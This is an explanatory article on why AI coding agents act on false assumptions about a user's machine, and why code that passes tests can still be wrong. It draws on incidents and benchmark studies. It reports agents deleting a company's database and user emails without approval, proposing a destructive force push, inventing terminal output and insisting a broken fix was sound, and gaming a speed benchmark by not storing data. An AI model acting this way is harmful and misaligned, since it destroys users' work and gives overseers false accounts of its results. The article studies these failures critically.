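# How AI coding assistants misjudge the user's system, and the faulty code and data loss that follow

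## What a coding agent does and what it knows of the machine

AI coding assistants are programs that write software from requests in ordinary language. Many current ones are coding agents, in which a language model works in a loop, running commands and editing files on a real machine and reading the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Some people use them for vibe coding, which means building software by describing it, without closely reading the resulting code.

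A coding agent has to act on assumptions about the user's machine, such as which files exist, which programs it can run, and which database a password opens. When an assumption is false, the agent may write code that almost works or run a command that deletes something the user needed. The problem drew wide notice in July 2025, when Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files while reorganising folders and an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's database, a loss for which Replit's chief executive publicly apologised, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

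### One small task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to rename a folder from `reports` to `archive`. The language model cannot do this itself because it only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the model's commands, returns the output and enforces permissions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of what commands may touch, a short note on the local environment and, last, the user's request. In Bolin's example, the environment note gives only the current working directory and the name of the shell (the program that interprets typed commands). At this point the prompt contains nothing about the directory's contents except the user's mention of `reports`.

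The model can output either a message to the user or a tool call, which specifies one action for the harness to carry out. A sensible tool call here is `ls`, which lists the contents of a folder. The harness runs it, appends the list to the prompt as text, and sends the prompt back to the model. The list includes `reports`, so the model next calls `mv reports archive`, using the Unix command that moves or renames files and folders. The harness runs this too, but `mv` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the harness can return only an empty output and an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, where zero means success by convention and anything else means failure. The model then writes that it has renamed the folder. Because this is a message and not a tool call, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

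Nothing in that loop forces the agent to check the result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but leaves the model to decide what each step requires. A careful agent would run `ls` again to check, but one that skipped this step would end with the same message.

If the user already has a folder called `archive`, `mv reports archive` moves `reports` into that folder instead of renaming it. The command prints nothing and returns zero, which indicates success. An agent that didn't run `ls` first, or missed that name in a long list, would report a successful rename while the files were in `archive/reports`. This is a silent error, meaning that no message alerts the agent or the user.

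Coding agents differ in their details but seem to share a general structure. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares six agents chosen to be unlike one another, including Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenHands, and finds the same four elements in each: a loop, tools, management of the text the model receives, and controls on what it may do.

### Text in place of the machine

The model has only the text it is given and what it learned in training, with no direct view of the machine. Training teaches it general facts, such as that `mv` renames folders and that a Python project often keeps its tests in a folder called `tests`, but not what is currently on this user's disk. The model has to infer anything that isn't in the text.

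Bolin defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the harness sends the conversation history again with every call. The agent's knowledge of the machine is a transcript of commands and outputs, each accurate, at best, for the moment when the command ran. If the user changes a file in another window, the old text stays in the transcript. Claude Code reduces this problem by adding a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk, but this doesn't help with databases or servers.

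Claude can open any file in a project, which is what Anthropic means when it tells users that Claude "sees your whole project". But a file's contents reach the model only when a tool call reads them, apart from a few items that load at the start of a session, such as the user's standing instructions.

The harness also removes text from the context window. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) lists full files, broad search results, failed commands and long test logs as competing for the space. Before each step, the harness selects which of this text the model will see. When the window is nearly full, most harnesses compact the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, reports that Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens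 of space remain. Its summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Late in a long task, an agent may therefore be working from a summary of what it read earlier.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a run in which an agent worked for 21 steps on a wrong inference. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to build a website inside an existing repository, a project folder whose history the program git tracks. At its second step, it issued a command to move into the repository. The command failed and printed nothing. The agent carried on as if it had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when git reported that there was no repository there. Until then, no text the agent received contradicted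 its assumption, and the agent never checked it.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the error that decided the outcome in each of 1,184 failed trajectories (full records of an agent's actions and their results on one task). In 30.7% of cases, the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This was the most common of nine causes, ahead of missing knowledge at 24.0%. The category also includes false assumptions about the task, so the share that concerns the machine alone must be smaller. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

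### What "hallucination" means here

For chatbots, "hallucination" usually means a fluent statement with no basis in fact. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intent to deceive. Coding agents act as well as talk, so "hallucination" needs a broader meaning for them, and researchers differ on how broad to make it.

The tightest definition comes from Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*. They start from the system state, meaning the facts about the machine at a given moment: its files, installed packages, settings and so on. Call the state s and a proposed action a. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that the action takes for granted, and let ψ(p, s) be the result of checking one such condition p against the state. The hallucinations in the action are then the conditions that fail the check:

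H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

If that set is not empty, the action is a hallucinated tool call. For example, `mv reports archive` requires `reports` to exist in the current directory, so the call is hallucinated if it does not. One of their real examples is a line of code that imports `env` from a module that offers only `Env`.

By the formula, the rename into an existing `archive` folder should also count, since a rename assumes that the new name is free. Shan and colleagues found 9,595 hallucinated tool calls among 120,801 by starting from commands that had failed and edits that the harness had rejected, so their count would miss the rename and any other call that rests on a false assumption but runs without an error.

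*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) counts an agent's action as a hallucination when it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, to the history of the interaction, or to what the agent currently observes. This definition compares the action with the text the model had, whereas Shan and colleagues compare it with the machine. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, if a user changes a settings file after the agent has read it, and the agent acts on the old contents without seeing the change, its action is faithful to the text it had but wrong about the machine. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses a broader definition that includes erroneous operations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication, which covers nearly any mistake that begins inside the agent.

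For deleted files and broken software, the relevant comparison is between what the agent assumes and the actual state of the machine. A false state belief is a false proposition about the system state that an agent treats as true in its actions or statements. "Belief" is shorthand for how the agent behaves, not a claim about inner experience.

### Wrong about the machine, the request or the rule

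A false state belief is easy to confuse with misreading a request or disobeying an instruction, because all three can cause the same damage. In the folder example, the agent may wrongly assume that the name `archive` is free, which is an error about the machine. Or it may know exactly what is on the disk but misread the request, and change the folder when the user wanted a new heading on a web page called "reports". Or it may move files into the archive folder even though its context contains the user's clear instruction, "do not touch the archive folder".

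The mistakes also need different remedies. Inspecting the machine would have revealed the first, and asking the user would have revealed the second. Neither helps much when an agent ignores a clear instruction. The obvious remedy there is for the harness to block the action.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories and picked out 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 11.56% of these episodes, the agent had misread the code, the system state or the technical behaviour, for example by blaming a stale cache for a build failure that came from one file. In 26.95%, it had misread what the developer wanted, as when a request for pagination produced endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. In 38.33%, it had broken an explicit constraint. One agent, asked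 for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, produced a full migration workflow. An episode could have several labels, so the percentages overlap.

These figures don't establish that false state beliefs are the smaller problem, because Tang and colleagues could count only what a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. Users see at once when an agent breaks a rule they have just typed, but a false assumption about a server may not surface for weeks, and by then any complaint will be somewhere else. Some false state beliefs are also counted under other labels, such as the one for malformed commands and incorrect paths, which covers 2.87% of episodes. The label "disobeyed" is itself partly an inference, since a log shows that the agent received an instruction but not that the model understood it correctly.

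One error can also lead to another. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent running on Google's Gemini that was told to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. Its first command used `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and failed because the machine had no such program. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, and eventually created the folder under a different path. It ignored the instruction because of this mistaken belief about the machine, but someone who saw only the result would not know the reason.

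### Environments and permissions

How much damage an error does depends on what the agent can reach and whether its actions can be undone. A destructive action deletes or overwrites data and may be impossible to reverse. Version control, for which most programmers use git, stores successive snapshots of a project so that developers can return to an earlier one, but it doesn't protect work that nobody has committed to a snapshot yet. A backup is a separate copy of data, and it gives better protection if it is recent and stored away from the original. Companies usually also keep a production version of a service, which is the live system customers use, and a separate staging version for testing. The same command can be harmless in staging and disastrous in production.

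Claude Code takes its own snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says the snapshots cover only file changes, not actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, treats them as separate settings that work together. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual one for local work, it can edit files inside the project and run routine commands there. Full access removes the restrictions on files and network, and if the approval policy is also set to never ask, the agent's commands run without sandbox limits or the user's approval. Bolin notes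 that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own shell commands, and that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

Asking before every action is tedious, and some programmers let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic has also replaced most permission prompts on its individual and team plans with a classifier, a model that reviews each tool call and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users can still switch to a manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before file edits and shell commands. But a command such as `mv reports archive` looks the same in the prompt whether or not a folder called `archive` already exists.

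## How an agent comes to believe something false about the system

A false belief about the system usually begins with an ordinary step in the agent's work. The model may guess at something it has not looked up, misread what a command returned, rely on a fact that has since changed, or apply a correct fact to the wrong file or server. In a long session, the harness may also drop a fact when it summarises the conversation. These five causes overlap, and it is often hard to tell from a log which one was involved, because logs record the agent's commands but not always the reasons for them.

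### Filling a gap with what is usual elsewhere

Software projects resemble one another, so a model that has learned the common patterns can often guess correctly where a file is or what a function is called. Guessing saves the step of checking, but a wrong guess looks the same as a right one in the command the model writes.

Shan and colleagues give an example from a project that keeps a package called `textual` in a folder called `src`, so its path is `src/textual`. An agent wrote code that imported `textual.src`. The dots in a Python import run from the outer package to the inner one, so `textual.src` means `src` inside `textual`, the reverse of the actual layout.

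In the definition's notation, running this code is the action a, and the conditions it depends on, φ(a), include importable(`textual.src`). To check this condition, one looks for a module of that name in the repository, the standard library and the installed packages. There is none, so the condition belongs to H(a, s) and the call is hallucinated, even if all its other conditions hold. The definition does not explain why the agent got the layout wrong. The agent may never have looked, or it may have seen both names and put them in the wrong order.

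Other cases in the same paper look more like guesses from convention. An agent fixing Django, a framework for building websites, tried to run tests from a file called `tests.py` in the folder `django/db/models/fields`. Many projects keep their tests beside the code, but Django keeps its tests in a separate `tests` folder with its own script for running them. Another agent tried to import `DVC` from the package `dvc`, which exists but contains nothing called `DVC`. Agents also guess how the harness's own tools work. One ran `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the argument after the search term should be a file name, so the tool treated `100` as a file.

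*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) groups guesses about the system with invented requirements. An agent may assume a programming interface that does not exist, or decide that a data store should discard entries older than thirty days when nobody asked for that. Both are fabrications, but only the assumed interface is a false belief about the system.

### Missing or misreading a result

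Checking the system helps only if the agent takes the result into account. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory had not noticed when a command failed without printing anything. Output can also be incomplete. In 2025, Surge AI, which supplies training data for language models, published a detailed trace of such a case.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were given a bug to fix in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user saved a table as a web page, astropy ignored the requested number format and wrote every number at full precision. The correct fix adds two lines.

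Gemini found the right file, `html.py`, and printed it. The file was too long, so the terminal returned only the beginning and the end, with a warning that the middle was missing. The missing part showed which class and method the relevant lines belonged to. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with functions, which are called methods.) Gemini carried on as if it had read the whole file. It named the class and the method correctly, probably from its training data, but it also said that the class inherits its behaviour from a class called `BaseWriter`, which does not exist.

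Gemini then attributed a method to `BaseWriter`, and a few turns later it wrote out that method's code, including a call to `get_str_vals`. It also printed a second file, `core.py`, but the terminal cut this output too, leaving out all the relevant code, and Gemini again failed to notice. Its proposed fix replaced one line of `html.py` with a call to `get_str_vals`. Astropy does have a method with that name, but it takes different arguments and does a different job.

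To make the edit, Gemini needed the number of the line to replace. It wrote commands and made-up terminal output in its reasoning instead of running a command to find the number. The invented outputs put the line at 365, 364 and 362. Gemini settled on 362, but the line was at 440.

An error then prompted Gemini to query the terminal properly and correct the line number, but it kept the fix, which still depended on the invented class. When the code failed because `get_str_vals` had received one argument too many, Gemini spent 22 turns trying small repairs. Several of the later failures came from indentation errors introduced by its own edits, and it repeatedly wrote that the logic of the fix was sound. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 modified lines.

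Claude Sonnet 4 also assumed inheritance that did not exist, but it went back to the code when it hit runtime errors and eventually found the fix. GPT-5 noticed that the output was cut off, read the missing part and solved the task on the first attempt. Surge AI calls the Gemini run extreme, and newer models have replaced all three, so the case is weak evidence of how often such spirals happen now. But it does show how they can grow, because the model's own statements sit in the context window beside the terminal's real output, and a later step can build on either.

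### Relying on something that has changed

Information that an agent read correctly can become false while the agent is still working. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with a small online shop that ships orders free at or above a set amount. An agent read the settings file, where the threshold was 100. The experimenters then lowered the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view and asked whether an order of 60 would ship free. The agent said no. Its transcript still contained the old value, and no command had failed.

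When an agent rereads a file, its transcript gains a new copy but keeps the old ones, and an outdated copy can mislead the agent in a later edit. *CORVUS* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4 worked on a set of programming tasks, 834 of its 3,207 file reads (26%) repeated an earlier read. Other facts change without any edit to the project. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until an update to the graphics driver leaves it with too little memory.

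An agent may also start a session with outdated information. Many projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex, in which developers record how the project works. The harness loads this file at the start of every session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested what happens when a line in the file gives an old location. In one case, the line named the wrong folder for a certain kind of file. Given a vague bug report about those files, Claude Haiku used the outdated folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function, the counts fell to 4 and 12. In another case, the agents found the right file within two calls, and none turned to the outdated location.

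Across the experiment, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and cited the instruction file first in only 2 of them. In the other runs, a developer reading the logs would see an agent go to the wrong folder for no apparent reason.

An agent may misjudge a system even when it has the correct information. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose instruction file specifies `print`, a basic command for displaying messages, although every existing module has moved to a logging system. Across 40 projects, the two agents tested mostly followed the outdated file instead of the code. The paper attributes this to training, which gives instructions priority, and to the harness, which presents the file as an instruction but the code as tool output. With one sentence added to their instructions, the agents followed the code in nine choices out of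 ten, so they evidently could use the newer information.

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for harm caused by outdated information in 100 sessions sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A language model searched the sessions for chains of events in which the agent acted on an earlier fact despite evidence that it no longer applied, and caused a visible problem such as a failed task or an unsafe change. The model proposed 60 chains, and the researchers kept 40 after checking the cited passages and their order.

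Forty chains is a lot for 100 sessions, but it isn't a 40% failure rate, because one session can contain several chains, a model did the annotation, and the sessions come mainly from one family of agents. Peng and colleagues call the chains candidates. Their search required contradictory evidence somewhere in the session, so it would have missed an outdated fact that nothing in the log contradicted.

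Their controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that false memory records cause failures. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, first with correct memory records and then with one record falsified, keeping everything else the same. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly and safely fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. In one example, the stored record lists a git branch (a separate line of development) as unprotected, but the project has since protected it. The agent relies on the record and proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the shared server.

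Deleting the false record instead of correcting it reduced unsafe actions to 9.3%, but the agent completed only 45.3% of the tasks because it lacked information it needed. On another set of 150 tasks with false records, the researchers explicitly told the agent to inspect the current workspace. It did so in 105 tasks and completed only 42.0% of the 150. The researchers planted the errors deliberately, so these experiments measure how much harm a false record can do, not how often one arises.

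### Mistaking what a name refers to

A fact can be up to date and still belong to something else. Peng and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a defective record. Let r̂ be the record that the agent retrieves and r* the correct, current record of the same fact. Let v be a record's value, and let A(r̂, T) be 1 if the retrieved record applies to the task T and 0 if it does not. The record is defective when

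v(r̂) ≠ v(r*) or A(r̂, T) = 0

The inequality covers a record whose value is wrong or outdated, and the condition on A covers a record that is true of one branch or server when the agent is working on another. For example, "The branch is unprotected" might be true of a developer's experimental branch but false of the main one.

File paths can cause the same confusion, because many are relative to the current working directory. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, an agent ran `python reproduce.py` from a directory that contained no such file, and the command failed. If that directory had contained a different `reproduce.py`, Python would have run it. The command `mv reports archive` is similarly ambiguous, since `archive` may be a new name or an existing folder.

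Credentials are harder still to interpret, because a password or access key rarely shows which system it opens. Suppose a settings file holds a database address and password under the label `DATABASE_URL`, which is often the same in staging and production. An agent that connects will probably find the same tables in both, since a staging copy is meant to resemble the live system. Even though every query returns accurate results, the agent could still be wrong about which database it is in. The address may show which one it is, but only if the agent reads it and knows which server is which.

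### Losing a fact in a summary

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex all use a language model to write the summary that replaces a long conversation. Gemini CLI is the only agent in the study that then prompts the model to check whether the summary has lost anything critical.

An agent can recover much of what a summary drops by rereading its files, which are still on disk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long programming and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same whether the harness summarised early and often or late and rarely. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse with early summaries on one of the three benchmarks.

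What the user types often exists only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues took 44 SWE-chat sessions in which the harness had summarised the conversation at least once, and used a language model to extract 269 requirements that users had stated before a summary. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model acting as judge. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of descriptions of features to build, but 36.8% of exclusions such as "don't touch this file".

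Repeated summaries make this worse, since each one starts from the last. In one benchmark, the task had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth about two, even though the model had been instructed to preserve constraints. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without the rules. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

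In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent behaves after its conversation is summarised. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before the harness summarised the conversation. Afterwards, a user message told it to carry on but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary cut the number from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction accounts for much of the damage, but not all of it.

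Wang and colleagues report far heavier losses than Salle and colleagues do. On records of coding agents at work, none of the summarisers they tested kept more than 28.6% of the constraints in the original bug reports, compared with the 81% that survived in SWE-chat. Part of the gap may be because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. The SWE-chat figure is probably the better guide to what users of commercial agents experience, although 44 sessions is a small sample.

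Both studies measured lost instructions, so they give no rate for lost facts about the machine. The two can be hard to separate. A user might mention a fact about the system early on, such as that the folder `old` holds the only copies of some photographs. An agent that loses this fact can list the folder again and see every file, but the listing will not show that no other copies exist.

### How many tool calls rest on false assumptions

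In the best count so far, Shan and colleagues found 9,595 hallucinated tool calls in 4,398 trajectories, about 8% of all the tool calls. Agents that completed the task were still wrong about the machine fairly often, with at least one such call in 32.3% of successful runs, compared with 46.6% of failed ones. Some of this difference comes from length, since failed runs averaged about 30 actions and successful runs about 16. Per action, the rates are closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones.

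Most of the errors were simple. Mistakes about the file system, such as using a path that does not exist, made up 43.3% of them. Another 41.9% were mistakes about Python's namespace (the modules and names that code can use), including the `textual.src` import. Misuse of the harness's own tools accounted for 14.7%.

Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes that each began with a hallucinated call whose intended target they could identify. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran the command correctly, after a median of 3 steps and 22.4K tokens. In the other 30.3%, it never did, and it continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. This doesn't prove that the hallucinated call caused the failure, since a hard task may produce both.

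Shan and colleagues drew these trajectories from 80,036 runs that the cloud company Nebius released in 2024. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, various open-weight models produced the runs, and the later rounds mostly used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. These models are about two years old and were weak at programming by current standards. Only 13,389 of the runs solved their task. The model Nebius trained on this data solved 19.2% of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. In 2025, Surge AI put the best models at around 67% on a version of the same benchmark.

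The 8% rate is therefore probably too high for current agents. The mix of errors may also be different for them, because every run used the same harness, SWE-agent, to fix bugs in Python code, and more than a third of the hallucinated calls gave bad paths to that harness's editor.

In newer runs, Shan and colleagues also tested a detector that checks tool calls before they execute. It found hallucinated calls worth acting on in 79 of 475 runs with Qwen3.8, or about 17%, compared with 43.9% of the older trajectories. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the detector caught only 72% of the hallucinated calls in its main test and the tasks were different. The problem seems to have shrunk with newer models but not disappeared.

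### Errors with and without a failure message

The calls that Shan and colleagues counted in the older trajectories all produced an error or a rejection. Such a failure wastes time and tokens, but the message gives the agent something to correct. The message may not be enough, as Gemini's 22 turns of failed repairs show, but most agents in the study recovered within a few steps.

Silent errors leave no such trace. The wrong answer about free shipping, the code that followed an outdated convention and the deleted emails all came from steps that ran normally. Shan and colleagues' figures don't show how common these errors are.

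Whether an agent gets an error message when it acts on a false belief depends partly on what is on the machine. Suppose an agent wants to delete some generated files and runs `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder `build` and everything in it. If the folder doesn't exist, the command fails and the agent learns that it was wrong. If the folder contains generated files, the next build recreates them. But if the user is an architect who keeps drawings of buildings there, the command deletes the drawings, prints nothing and returns zero, which indicates success.

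In the architect's case, the path exists, so checking for it wouldn't catch the false assumption that the contents of `build` are disposable. That assumption belongs in φ(a) with the rest, but a program can't check it because the disk doesn't record which files matter to the user. The agent would have to open the files or ask the user before running the command.

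## Why the code is often almost right

A request in plain English leaves out some of what the user wants from a program. Suppose the owner of a small online shop tells an agent to add a refund button to the order page. The owner hasn't said whether customers can return one item out of several, whether the shop also refunds postage, how long after a purchase the button should work, or what should happen if someone presses it twice. The code has to do something in each case, so the agent decides, and it may not tell the owner what it chose.

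Many of these guesses will be right, and a wrong one may not stop the program from running. The button appears and ordinary refunds go through, so the owner learns of the mistake only when an unusual order comes in.

A more detailed request helps, but people can't write down everything they want in advance. Krentsel and colleagues argue that judging a particular result is often easier than stating the general rule behind it. In one of their examples, someone doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

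Other requirements seem too obvious to mention. The same paper describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made the store about six times faster by not saving the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the new code could regenerate them when the benchmark read them, and it passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put into it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought of it.

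### The requirement gap and the model gap

To explain how such code gets accepted, Krentsel and colleagues define six quantities:

- I, the stakeholder intent, is what the people responsible for the software want it to do once it is in use.
- R, the requirements, are the recorded constraints on acceptable behaviour, such as the user's request or a specification.
- W, the real world, is everything about the setting in which the program will run, including conditions that nobody knows about.
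- M, the environment model, is the set of conditions that the check represents or assumes. ("Model" here does not mean a language model.)
- P, the implementation, is the code and its configuration.
- E, the evaluator, is the procedure for accepting or rejecting the code, such as a test suite or a review.

The agent keeps revising P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

Neither I nor W appears in this formula. A pass is evidence that the code meets the written requirements (R) under the assumed conditions (M), but the user needs code that does what they want (I) in the real world (W). The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W. The key-value store had both gaps, because R didn't include keeping the values, and M contained predictable values where real users would supply arbitrary ones.

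A requirement gap can come from an omission, as in that case, or from ambiguous wording. "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a company's network engineers and another to its billing team. Two requirements can also conflict, for instance if every request must be both encrypted and very fast, and nobody has said which matters more. Written requirements also go out of date as people change what they want.

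False state beliefs are only one part of the model gap. M also covers, for example, how many people will use the program at once and what happens when another service fails.

A test suite can also check less than R requires, because it tries only some of the cases that the requirements cover. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. A mathematical proof that P satisfies R under M would close this gap but not the other two, because the proof takes R and M as given.

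Human programmers face the same gaps, but an experienced one usually knows something about the company and its customers that the request leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues argue that agents often lack this knowledge. They add that agents can try many more versions of the code against the same tests, so agents are more likely to end up with code that fits the tests better than the user's needs. Their argument is based on examples, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

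### A refund that never arrives

One of those examples is an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. The paper describes it in one sentence, but a few made-up orders show what could go wrong.

Suppose the shop's owner asks for code that refunds customers when they report a faulty item. The agent adds its own rule to ignore any request with the same order number and amount as an earlier one. This seems sensible, since people do sometimes click a button twice.

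| Order | Refund requests | Shop owes | Program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001: one lamp at €40 | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| 1002: one scarf at €25 | €25, then €25 again from a double click | €25 | €25 |
| 1003: two mugs at €15 each | €15 for a cracked mug, then €15 a week later when the other one cracks | €30 | €15 |

The agent also writes two tests, one with a single request, like order 1001, and one with a repeated request, like order 1002. Both pass. The customer with the mugs is €15 short, and the program reports no error because it works as the agent designed it.

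In the notation, the agent has worked from a version of R with an extra rule, which I does not support. The tests contain the same rule, so E accepts the code. A test for order 1003 might not help if the same agent writes it, because the agent could easily record €15 as the correct answer. The owner would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had asked whether a customer may claim the same amount twice on one order.

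In a slightly different version of this example, the model gap causes the same loss. Suppose the owner does want the shop to ignore double clicks, and says so. The agent identifies repeats by their request number, assuming that every request has a different one. But the shop's web form restarts its numbering at 1 each morning. When a customer sends request 7 on Tuesday, the program finds Monday's request 7 and drops the new one. The tests all use different numbers, so they pass. The rule is what the owner wanted, but the agent was wrong about how the system numbers requests. It could have found this out by looking at two days of past requests.

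Krentsel and colleagues distinguish such fabrications from reward hacking, in which an agent produces bad code because that code scores better. The benchmark measured speed, and leaving out the storage made the key-value store faster, but nothing rewarded the agent for inventing a rule about refunds.

### Checking code that has passed its tests

Researchers have measured how often passing code is wrong, mostly with SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports mentioned earlier. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. The agent then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

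In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then had a language model write new tests designed to pass with the human fix and fail with the tool's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference isn't always an error, because a bug report often allows more than one solution. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly incorrect. By extrapolation, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and that this inflates the tools' scores by a little over six percentage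 points.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off. SymPy checks coordinates using a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, this function returned something that Python counts as true, whatever the number was. The human developers changed the check so that it tests whether the imaginary part is zero. The tool CodeStory made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation is off. Both changes remove the false error, and CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark, but its patch also lets users create points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to reject.

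Another way to judge a patch is to ask whether a project would accept it. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a small test of this kind. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found that the projects could not have used any of them without changes.

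Only one of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing submission up to standard, on tasks that had originally taken the developers 1.3 hours. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so a small private program would probably have needed less work.

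METR (2026) followed this with a larger study. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who help decide which changes go into those projects, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

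The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. Reviewers are evidently not very consistent, so METR divided the agents' approval rate by this figure. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed, and the agents' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

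The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the rejection rate overstates how much of the passing code malfunctioned. METR found that the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches which would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults.

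Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate of 11% is a better guide to how often code that passes its tests is wrong, though it is for tools built on older models. Current agents may do better, but the reason for the errors doesn't depend on the model. The tests for the SymPy bug didn't include an imaginary coordinate with evaluation switched off, so they gave the same result for both fixes.

### Tests that reject correct code

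A test can also fail code that does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description.

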